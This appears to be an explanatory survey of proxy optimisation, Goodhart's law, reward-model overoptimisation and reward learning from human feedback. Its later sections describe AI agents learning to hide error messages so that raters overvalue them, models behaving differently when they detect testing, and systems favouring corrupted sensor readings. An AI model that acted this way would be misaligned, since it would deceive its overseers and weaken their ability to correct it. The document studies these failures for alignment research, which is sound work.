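Each model also did reasonably well at finding patients who ranked high on the other two quantities, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to reject cost as the prediction target. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Training the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

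The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records, so people who get less care may look healthier than they are, and the true gap may be larger. None of the three models predicted the programme's actual target, which is the effect of an intervention: how much each patient would benefit from joining.

### A drug that improved the proxy and raised the death rate

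Heart-attack survivors often have ventricular ectopy, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the trial first gave patients the drugs openly to find those in whom a drug suppressed 80–90% of the extra beats. It then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the proxy, the number of extra beats, while taking a drug.

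The trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the deaths by cause after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
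| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Fainting, repeat heart attacks and several other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a trial that recorded only these and the extra beats would have made the drugs look successful.

The earlier records fitted at least two explanations. Extra beats might cause sudden death, or damaged heart muscle might cause both the extra beats and the deaths. Suppressing the beats would help only if the first were true. CAST did not settle which is right, since the drugs may have killed patients in some other way that outweighed any benefit, and the investigators did not know the mechanism. But the trial identified the drugs' effect on survival, which is what doctors needed to know.

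### Choosing the highest score

Optimisation can also mislead when a proxy is right on average. Suppose a company scores 1,000 designs and builds the one with the highest score. Each score M is the design's true value G plus an independent error N, and G and N both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 4.6. The expected true value of a design with score m is

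E(G | M = m) = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)) = m / 2.

The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3 on average, and the other 2.3 points of its score are luck. A perfect test would have found a design worth 3.2.

| Number of designs | Winning score | Winner's true value | Best true value available | Winner's true value if 1% of scores have large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
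| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 |

With bell-curve errors, testing more designs keeps improving the winner, although its score still averages twice its true value. The last column adds heavy-tailed errors, which are rare but far larger than usual. One test in a hundred has a fault that adds at least 10 points. Half of these faults add more than 20 points, a quarter add more than 40, and so on. A batch of ten designs usually has no faulty tests. A batch of 1,000 has about ten, and the winner is almost always the design whose test had the largest fault, so its true value is no better than average.

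A company that knew about the faults could ignore scores above 8 and recover nearly all of the lost value. But the scores alone can't show whether a score of 50 is a fault or an exceptional design. Even with bell-curve errors, the same distribution of scores would arise if the test were perfect and true values had variance 2, or if the designs were all equally good and the scores were pure noise. The winner would be worth 4.6 in the first case and nothing in the second. Scoring more designs would not distinguish these cases, but scoring each design twice would if the errors in the two scores were independent, because the covariance between the scores would then equal the variance of the true values.

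The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to many ways a measure fails once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four of these ways in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The wind gauge and cobra examples in the table are theirs.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | What could reveal it |
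|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing a large error | The best of 1,000 designs | A second, independent measurement |
| Extremal | The proxy and the target are related differently at extreme values | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit | Measurements of the target at the extremes |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its link with the target | Drugs that suppress extra heartbeats | An experiment that records the target |
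| Adversarial | Other people respond to the metric for their own ends | People said to have bred cobras in colonial India to collect a bounty on dead ones | Measurements of the target after the incentive begins |

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also the mildest kind if errors follow a bell curve, because the true value still rises with the score, while the other kinds can make the true value fall.

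### Reward models and the distance from the starting model

Developers of language models optimise a proxy when they train with human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to give each response y a score r(y) that predicts these choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

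A one-point lead means that people should prefer the response 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the model before this training and π is the model after it.

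The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the old model's:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

If the old model gave a response 1% of the time and the new one always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, just as they would choose the best of 1,000 designs. The usual formula for the divergence of this best-of-n method is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 responses.

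To see what happens to true quality during this process, researchers need a score for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It supplied the labels for training smaller proxy reward models, and then scored the responses of a language model optimised against those proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, in which the language model is adjusted by trial and error, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

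R = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL,

with fitted constants α and β (this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty). With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at about 1.5 when the KL divergence is 55 and returns to zero at about 400.

Larger language models performed better overall but gained less from the optimisation. The gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score.

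Some methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula also fitted these methods, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

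### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. There are M comparisons, and the KL divergence from the starting model can be at most K. The average gain in gold reward, Δ, then satisfies

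Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two limits on the gain, one of which comes from the divergence, and the smaller one applies. The starting model chooses responses without regard to their gold rewards, so the gold rewards of its choices follow a bell curve. For any positive t, an inequality from information theory then limits the gain of a model within divergence K to K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

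The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of the others is the average. At most, a model can find the best of those 2pM responses, and the highest of m draws from a bell curve is roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The exact version of this argument gives the term log(1 + 2pM).

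The bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, including methods without a reward model. Aouad and colleagues also show that a gain of the same order is possible. If the M comparisons cover every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, they reveal the set's full ranking. The model can then choose high-ranked responses from the set as far as the divergence limit allows. When people's choices are noisy, ranking the responses by how many comparisons each one wins is good enough.

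Here are the limits with σ = 1 and p = 0.01.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | KL divergence needed to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 1 million | 4.45 | 9.9 |
| 10 million | 4.94 | 12.2 |

Going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises the ceiling by 14%, and going to ten million raises it by another 11%. If the developer keeps the divergence at 5, extra comparisons don't raise the ceiling, which is 3.16 in every row.

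To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold scorer's comparisons of responses that another model had written to 1,000 prompts. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxy to pick the best of N, and recorded the highest average gold score for any N.

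For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. According to the √(log M) fit, another tenfold increase in comparisons, to three million, would raise the peak score by only about 30% as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

The experiment gives good evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula, √(log M). A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √(log M) when labels were noisy. With exact labels, √(log M) fit better for the two larger proxies, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from more varied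 prompts rather than more comparisons. The researchers also found the best N using the gold scores, which a developer without a gold scorer could not do.

The bound also does not explain why the gold score eventually falls. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, allowing more divergence than the data can support neither raises nor lowers the gold score. The score therefore falls because trained reward models differ from this ideal, for example by giving very high scores to unfamiliar responses.

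### Errors that more labels do not remove

In these experiments, the gold scorer provided the labels, so the proxy learned more about the quantity the researchers were measuring as they added labels. Random mistakes in the labels did little to change this, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. When the researchers added noise to the gold scorer's choices, 33.6% of the labels changed, but the peak gold score still grew roughly in line with √(log M).

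Consistent mistakes in people's judgments don't average out with more data. Suppose a response's quality and the confidence of its tone are independent, each with variance 1, and people judge responses by the sum of the two. With enough comparisons, a reward model could learn this sum perfectly and predict people's choices as well as possible. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would then score 4.6, but its quality would be only 2.3. Collecting a hundred times more comparisons would not change either number. The comparisons would look the same if a confident tone really were half of what makes a response good. Features of a response that raters can't see cause a similar problem.

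Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, likewise distinguish a wrong objective from errors caused by limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, which more resources can reduce. They also argue that developers can't tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful, so they need to limit how far they optimise. Scaling laws can help predict that point when a gold scorer is available, but they can't replace the gold scorer.

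The gold scorer in these experiments is also a proxy, because it is a reward model with whatever consistent mistakes it learned from its own training data. If it overrates long responses, its labels pass on that bias, the language model learns to write longer responses, and the gold score rises. The curves therefore show how far the proxy's scores differ from the gold scorer's, but not any mistakes the two share. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which response was better, so their results have the same limitation. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

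### A legal model that stopped answering

A hand-written scoring formula has no sampling error, so training on one shows what optimisation does to a proxy that is simply wrong. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, but not on whether the response gave an answer or whether that answer was right.

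On 320 questions that were not in the training data, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training. The "true reward", which the training did not use, stayed near zero. It was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
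| Right answers, as a share of usable answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The average true reward barely changed, but the model became much less useful to someone who needed an answer. Before training, it was right on 50% of questions and wrong on 40%, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, it was right on about 7% and wrong on about 4%, for an average of 0.03. The drop in the average was small because silence scores zero and the model had done little better than guessing to begin with.

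Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering earns the highest possible reward under their proxy, but a long response full of citations earns the same reward with or without an answer at the end. The length limit better explains the missing answers. Responses could have at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit. By the end of training, responses used all 256 tokens, and the prompt had asked for the answer last, so many answers may have been cut off. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned habit of not answering, and that running the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

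The apparent rise in accuracy when the model answered rests on only about 35 answers, and that accuracy fell in a smaller test. The experiment also used one model, one random seed and one set of weights in the formula, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to other cases. However, the formula rewarded the useless responses, and more legal questions would not have corrected that. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first, limiting the reward for length to what fits, and rewarding correct answers. They calculate that a bare correct answer would need a bonus of about 2 points to compete with a long response full of legal language.

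### Whether to blame the proxy or the maximising

Proxies are often useful, and sometimes people can't make a decision without one. Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the danger lies in maximising them, and that using a proxy may be fine for someone who doesn't optimise too hard.

Neth's main example has two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, but only happiness can be measured. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The true value peaks at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. The table follows someone who keeps raising x and gives up as little y as possible.

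| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3.5 | 3.12 | 6.62 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Raising happiness from 3.32 to 4 lowers true value by 0.64, and raising it the last quarter of a point to its maximum lowers true value by another 1.75. Stopping a little short of the maximum therefore avoids most of the loss, which supports Neth's advice.

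A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Neth reproduces, generalises the example. If the proxy leaves out a feature that uses up resources, maximising the proxy drives that feature to its lowest possible value. At any higher value, reducing the feature would free resources for something the proxy counts.

Whether this makes things worse depends on the starting point. Someone who starts with x and y both at 2 has a true value of 4 and ends up better off at 4.25, even though beauty has disappeared. Neth therefore adds the condition that, at the start, some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing, though the theorem does not establish how soon. The theorem also assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees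 resources, so it doesn't apply if the only way to raise the proxy also raises the omitted feature, as when a school can raise test scores only by teaching well.

The health-cost algorithm shows that maximising a proxy is not the only source of harm. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score throughout the range of scores, so choosing fewer or more patients would not have made the scores fair. Changing what the algorithm predicted, while keeping the same inputs and training process, removed 84% of this excess illness. A better proxy can therefore help even without reducing optimisation.

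Stopping early also requires some information about the target. Neth considers maximising a proxy until things start to get worse, but notes that it is often hard to tell when that happens. Sahoo and Shenk could tell because they had the correct answers to 84 test questions. Accuracy on these fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while the proxy reward was rising. A developer with those answers could have stopped training within the first tenth of the run.

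## Inferring goals from behaviour and human feedback

Hand-written scoring formulas can fail because nobody has written down exactly what people want. Another approach is to infer what people want from what they do, treating a person's goal as a hidden variable behind their recorded choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method, looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step the person can take, and the person is assumed to want a high total.

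### Different rewards, same choices

Suppose a commuter can go straight from home to work or stop at a café on the way. The states are home, café and work, and the trip ends at work. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so a reward counts for half as much if it comes one step later. Two different reward functions, R and R′, agree on the total discounted reward for each route.

| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
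| Home to work | 5 | 5 |
| Home to café | 1 | 6 |
| Café to work | 6 | −4 |
| Total for going straight to work | 5 | 5 |
| Total for going via the café | 1 + 6/2 = 4 | 6 − 4/2 = 4 |

Under R, the commuter gets little reward from going to the café and a lot from leaving it for work. Under R′, the commuter enjoys going to the café and dislikes leaving. The commuter takes the same route under both, and that route beats the alternatives by the same margin.

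R′ comes from R by potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for the state where the trip ends, and let

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′. Here Φ is 10 for the café and 0 for home. Arriving at the café therefore adds 5, and leaving it subtracts 10, which counts for half because it comes a step later. On any trip, the potentials of the states along the way cancel like this, so the total changes only by −Φ(start). Every trip from home changes by the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

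In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of the reward function unlimited data of various kinds would determine. For the commuter, let a be the reward for going from home to work, b for home to café, and c for café to work.

| Data | What they determine |
|---|---|
| The commuter always takes the best route | a > b + c/2 |
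| The commuter usually takes the better route, with a known rate of error | a − b − c/2 = 1 |
| A person compares complete trips, with a known rate of error | a − b − c/2 = 1 |
| A person compares any parts of trips, with a known rate of error | a = 5, b = 1, c = 6 |

Errors help because their frequency shows how close the options are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an error rate of 27% means the options are one point apart. This determines the difference between the two routes but leaves the two potentials, Φ(home) and Φ(café), undetermined. Comparing parts of trips removes this ambiguity. If the commuter compares going to the café with doing nothing, they should prefer the café 73% of the time under R and 99.8% under R′.

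A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only a ranking. Three outcomes worth 10, 6 and 0 rank the same as three worth 10, 4 and 0. But a coin flip between the best and the worst is worth 5, which is less than the middle outcome in the first case and more in the second. Perfect comparisons of definite outcomes therefore can't always determine the best choice when outcomes are uncertain. Noisy raters can reveal more than a ranking, but this depends on their errors following the assumed formula.

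If the learner only has to choose the commuter's route, it doesn't matter whether it finds R or R′. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment that produced the data, but they may not be enough in a new one. Suppose the commuter may now work from the café, so a trip can end there with no further reward. Ending at the café is worth 1 under R and 6 under R′, so a learner that had learned R′ would wrongly send the commuter there.

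Changes in the odds cause a similar problem. Suppose the commuter's train is late half the time and taking it is worth 5 on average. An on-time train might be worth 10 and a late one 0, or an on-time train might be worth 4 and a late one 6. If the train becomes punctual 90% of the time, taking it is worth 9 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. The commuter should then prefer it to a taxi worth 7 in the first case but not in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose odds have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can depend on how an action turns out, as it does here.

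The learner also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how goals lead to choices. If it assumes that the commuter discounts later rewards by only 10%, it will infer from the commuter's choice of the direct route that a > b + 0.9c. The true reward function doesn't satisfy this inequality, since 1 + 0.9 × 6 is 6.4, so the learner will rule that function out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors. For example, people seem to discount the future and treat risk differently from how most methods assume.

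### Mistakes and the opposite goal

A learner could try to infer the behavioural model and the goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this creates a worse ambiguity. They call the behavioural model a planner, p, which turns a reward function R into behaviour p(R). Suppose a chess player usually wins but has just lost a game through a blunder. Several pairs of planner and reward function account for every move the player makes.

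| Planner | Reward | The blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Good but fallible | Wants to win | A mistake |
| The same planner with its aim reversed | Wants to lose | A rare success |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | Wants nothing | Neither |
| Always makes the move with the highest reward | Wants to make exactly these moves | Intended |

The player who wants to lose is modelled with a reversed planner, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying this planner to the opposite reward reverses the goal twice, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because some planner always maps that reward to that behaviour. Watching the player in other games would not help, since the four explanations also agree there. But an assistant that acted on the wrong explanation might help the player lose.

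Simplicity does not settle whether a player is pursuing what they want or reliably doing the opposite, even though the second explanation sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner p and the reward R. Adding an instruction to reverse both turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), and the same instruction turns it back. The lengths of the two shortest programs therefore differ by at most c bits, the length of that instruction.

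The two explanations can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length, so a difference of 10 bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the proof doesn't show which explanation is shorter. That can depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which has nothing to do with the player. The player's behaviour can't correct the odds, because both explanations predict it equally well. Simplicity therefore gives no good reason to choose between these two, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, even if a particular prior strongly favours one. They acknowledge that their result fails for some languages and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

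A player's behaviour can be explained by saying that the player wants nothing, or that the player wants exactly these moves. Any program that explains the behaviour with a planner and a reward can run the planner on the reward to reproduce it, and a short addition then turns that behaviour into either of these two explanations. Both are therefore within c bits of the simplest possible explanation, where c is a small constant. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. As evidence, they cite studies in which judgements of rationality varied between cultures, between people and with the order of the questions.

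That evidence shows that people's judgements about mistakes contain information that isn't in the behaviour, but not that the process producing the behaviour is complicated. If a few goals and a common way of planning produce most of what people do, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the other two, so simplicity still wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

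*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories in physics always predict the same observations, it usually makes no practical difference which one we use. With goals it matters a great deal, because an assistant has to act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", which behaviour alone can't supply. One example is the assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This rules out the possibility that the player wants to lose, but not that the player wanted to make exactly these moves, including the blunder. Asking the player helps only if we assume that people tend to report their goals honestly, because the answer is more behaviour that a reversed planner could explain.

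### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers who train a model on human comparisons usually assume that raters know what they are comparing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI agent did. These raters form beliefs about the rest and use them to estimate the expected value of the agent's behaviour. Standard training then rewards the agent for how good its behaviour looks to the raters.

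In one of their examples, an agent has installed some drivers, worth 1 point, and can try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also turn off error messages before trying, but then failure subtracts 6, because people dislike not being told. The rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, either the agent stopped after the drivers or an attempt failed silently. A rater who thinks these equally likely values such a log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. If attempts succeed half the time, the agent's options have these average values.

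| Agent's choice | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try the second program with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second program with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on these ratings makes the agent hide errors, although showing them is better. With these numbers, the agent stops hiding them only if the rater is at least 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

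Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overvalues the agent's behaviour, counting only the cases where they do, and the underestimation error is the corresponding average for cases where they undervalue it.

- Deceptive inflation means that the agent has a higher overestimation error than the best agent and looks better to the rater.
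- Overjustification means that the agent has a lower underestimation error than the best agent but is truly worse.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. Suppose instead that the second program installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is best, at 1 point, but the rater values it at −4.4. The agent learns to attempt the installation with errors shown, which the rater correctly values at −2.5. This is overjustification, because the agent chooses a worse action to avoid looking bad.

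Lang and colleagues prove that if what the agent does fully determines what the rater sees, an agent that is best by the ratings but not truly best must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best agent that the ratings don't rank first. The reason is that

value to the rater = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

If the trained agent looks better but is actually worse, the overestimation error must be higher or the underestimation error lower. The definition of deception here uses only these averages, so it doesn't require intent. A rater who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge would estimate correctly on average, so neither failure would occur.

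A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can try to correct for them. If a rater praises a robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, the developer can attribute the praise to grasping rather than to what the hand did. This correction may still leave some ambiguity about the values. Lang and colleagues show that a change to the values leaves the feedback the same if, for every log, the change averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. If no such change could come from a different reward function, the feedback identifies the values up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

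The driver example remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks them equally likely, the ratings fit a value of 11 for each just as well as 1 for a success with errors shown and 21 for one with errors hidden. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would hide errors even though it had a perfect model of the rater.

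A second example, in which an agent installs Python and then perhaps the package NumPy, has no such ambiguity. If the log confirms only the Python installation, the agent may have stopped there or installed NumPy quietly. But the rater can recognise three other cases: stopping at once, failing to install NumPy without Python, and failing to install it after installing Python. The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the states the agent passes through, so the value of stopping after Python is that of the first case minus the second plus the third. The developer also knows how the rater divides their belief between stopping and a quiet success, and can therefore calculate the value of a quiet success from the rating of the unclear log.

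Lang and colleagues simulated four cases, two from each example. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of them, and training that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in all but the driver case with a 50% chance of success. Ambiguity remained in both driver cases, and the researchers attribute the correct result in the other one to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, though how small depends on the case.

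Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling beliefs about a few features that matter to the rater. Suppose a rater cares about whether a robot grasps the ball and whether it moves smoothly. They give a video 5 points if they believe the robot grasped the ball jerkily, and 7 if they believe it grasped the ball smoothly. Grasping is then worth 5 and smoothness 2. If the rater always believed that the two occurred together, the ratings would identify only the sum of their values.

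Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity, which is guaranteed when the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. When the exact beliefs are unknown, a broader model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings the true one allows. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested this. Completeness is harder to achieve with a broader model because there are more values to determine.

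### What tests of a trained model can show

Developers usually judge a trained model by its behaviour in tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identification problem. An alignment hypothesis, θ, describes how the model would behave in every possible interaction, but a test covers only a finite set of them. Two different hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable under a test if they are observationally equivalent for the evaluators.

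The paper's main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluators observe a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour may depend on clues that are correlated with being tested.
- At least two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions and differ on others.

So no test covering only those interactions can identify which of these hypotheses is true. For example, an agent might have to cross a bridge over lava, where the bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts the agent meets later. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another has learned to rely on guardrails and fails without them, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All three pass every test, and a million more layouts with guardrails would not distinguish them.

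The theorem is correct, but its third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. The conclusion doesn't depend on clues about being tested, since two models can differ on questions that nobody has asked. The theorem also doesn't show how often training produces models that pass a test and behave badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently depending on whether the prompt made the evaluation explicit. This shows that such models can exist, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training creates them.

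A second result in the paper is more useful to evaluators because it limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the information, in natural-log units, that everything the model can observe gives about whether it is being tested or used. The probability of any kind of response can then differ between the two by at most √(2I). For example, if the clues let a model guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. Realistic tests therefore reveal more about typical behaviour than about rare behaviour, since a 10-point limit is too loose to rule out a response that would be disastrous even once in a million conversations.

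Two models can behave identically on every possible input but respond differently to further training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 100 and 0.01. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product of the weights in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 2 in the first case and about 10,000 in the second. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that testing a model's outputs can't guarantee its alignment after an update. It also presents language models that pass standard tests but become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. Testing the model again after each update would provide evidence about the updated version.

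### Good outcomes and corrupted measurements

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, studies what happens when measurements can be wrong. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an AI system that predicts what sensors will show after each possible action and chooses the action with the best predicted readings. The readings might look good because people are safe and happy, or because something has corrupted the sensors. If both produce the same readings, training on readings alone can't teach the system to prefer actions that keep people safe and happy over actions that lead to corrupted sensors.

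ARC hopes that the two cases would involve different processes inside the predictor, and that some efficient procedure could tell them apart. It illustrates the difficulty with a test for prime numbers. Fermat's test takes a number n, picks a smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for some a. But a few composite numbers (Carmichael numbers) pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who wanted a large prime and searched the multiples of 3 above 3 for a number that passes for every a would find 561 first, since none of those multiples is prime.

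Intermediate steps of a closely related calculation distinguish 561 from a prime. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it could for a prime. But dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67 squared also leaves a remainder of 1. For a prime, only the remainders 1 and −1 have squares that leave 1, so 561 is composite. The Rabin–Miller test, which ARC describes, looks for numbers like 67.

This problem differs from the infection survey, in which no calculation could have recovered the prevalence. Whether 561 is prime depends only on the number itself, and a better procedure than Fermat's test can determine the answer. ARC worries that training might find something like Fermat's test but nothing like the better procedure, or that for some predictors no efficient procedure exists. The page's author knows of no clear example of such a predictor, but gives only about a 20% chance that a general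 theorem strong enough to solve the sensor problem will rule them out. Another option is to use better and more varied sensors, because corrupting one might leave evidence in others.

### Watching in more than one environment

New environments can remove some of the ambiguity about goals. When the commuter was allowed to end the trip at the café, the best choice under R differed from the best choice under R′, so seeing the commuter still go straight to work would rule out R′. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under all possible environment dynamics leaves only harmless ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards. The result assumes that the person has the same goals everywhere and always chooses well. New environments cannot distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because both pairs produce the same behaviour in every environment.

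Interventions can help when observation alone does not. *Problems with learning values from observation* describes a hypothetical brain chemical that determines happiness and makes people smile when there is enough of it. A learner that records only smiles and reported happiness can't tell whether smiling makes people happy. In the post, the learner is misled even though it also records the chemical. This is unlikely, because a regression on both smiling and the chemical would correctly give smiling no weight. If the chemical is hidden, asking randomly chosen people to smile would show whether smiling affects happiness.

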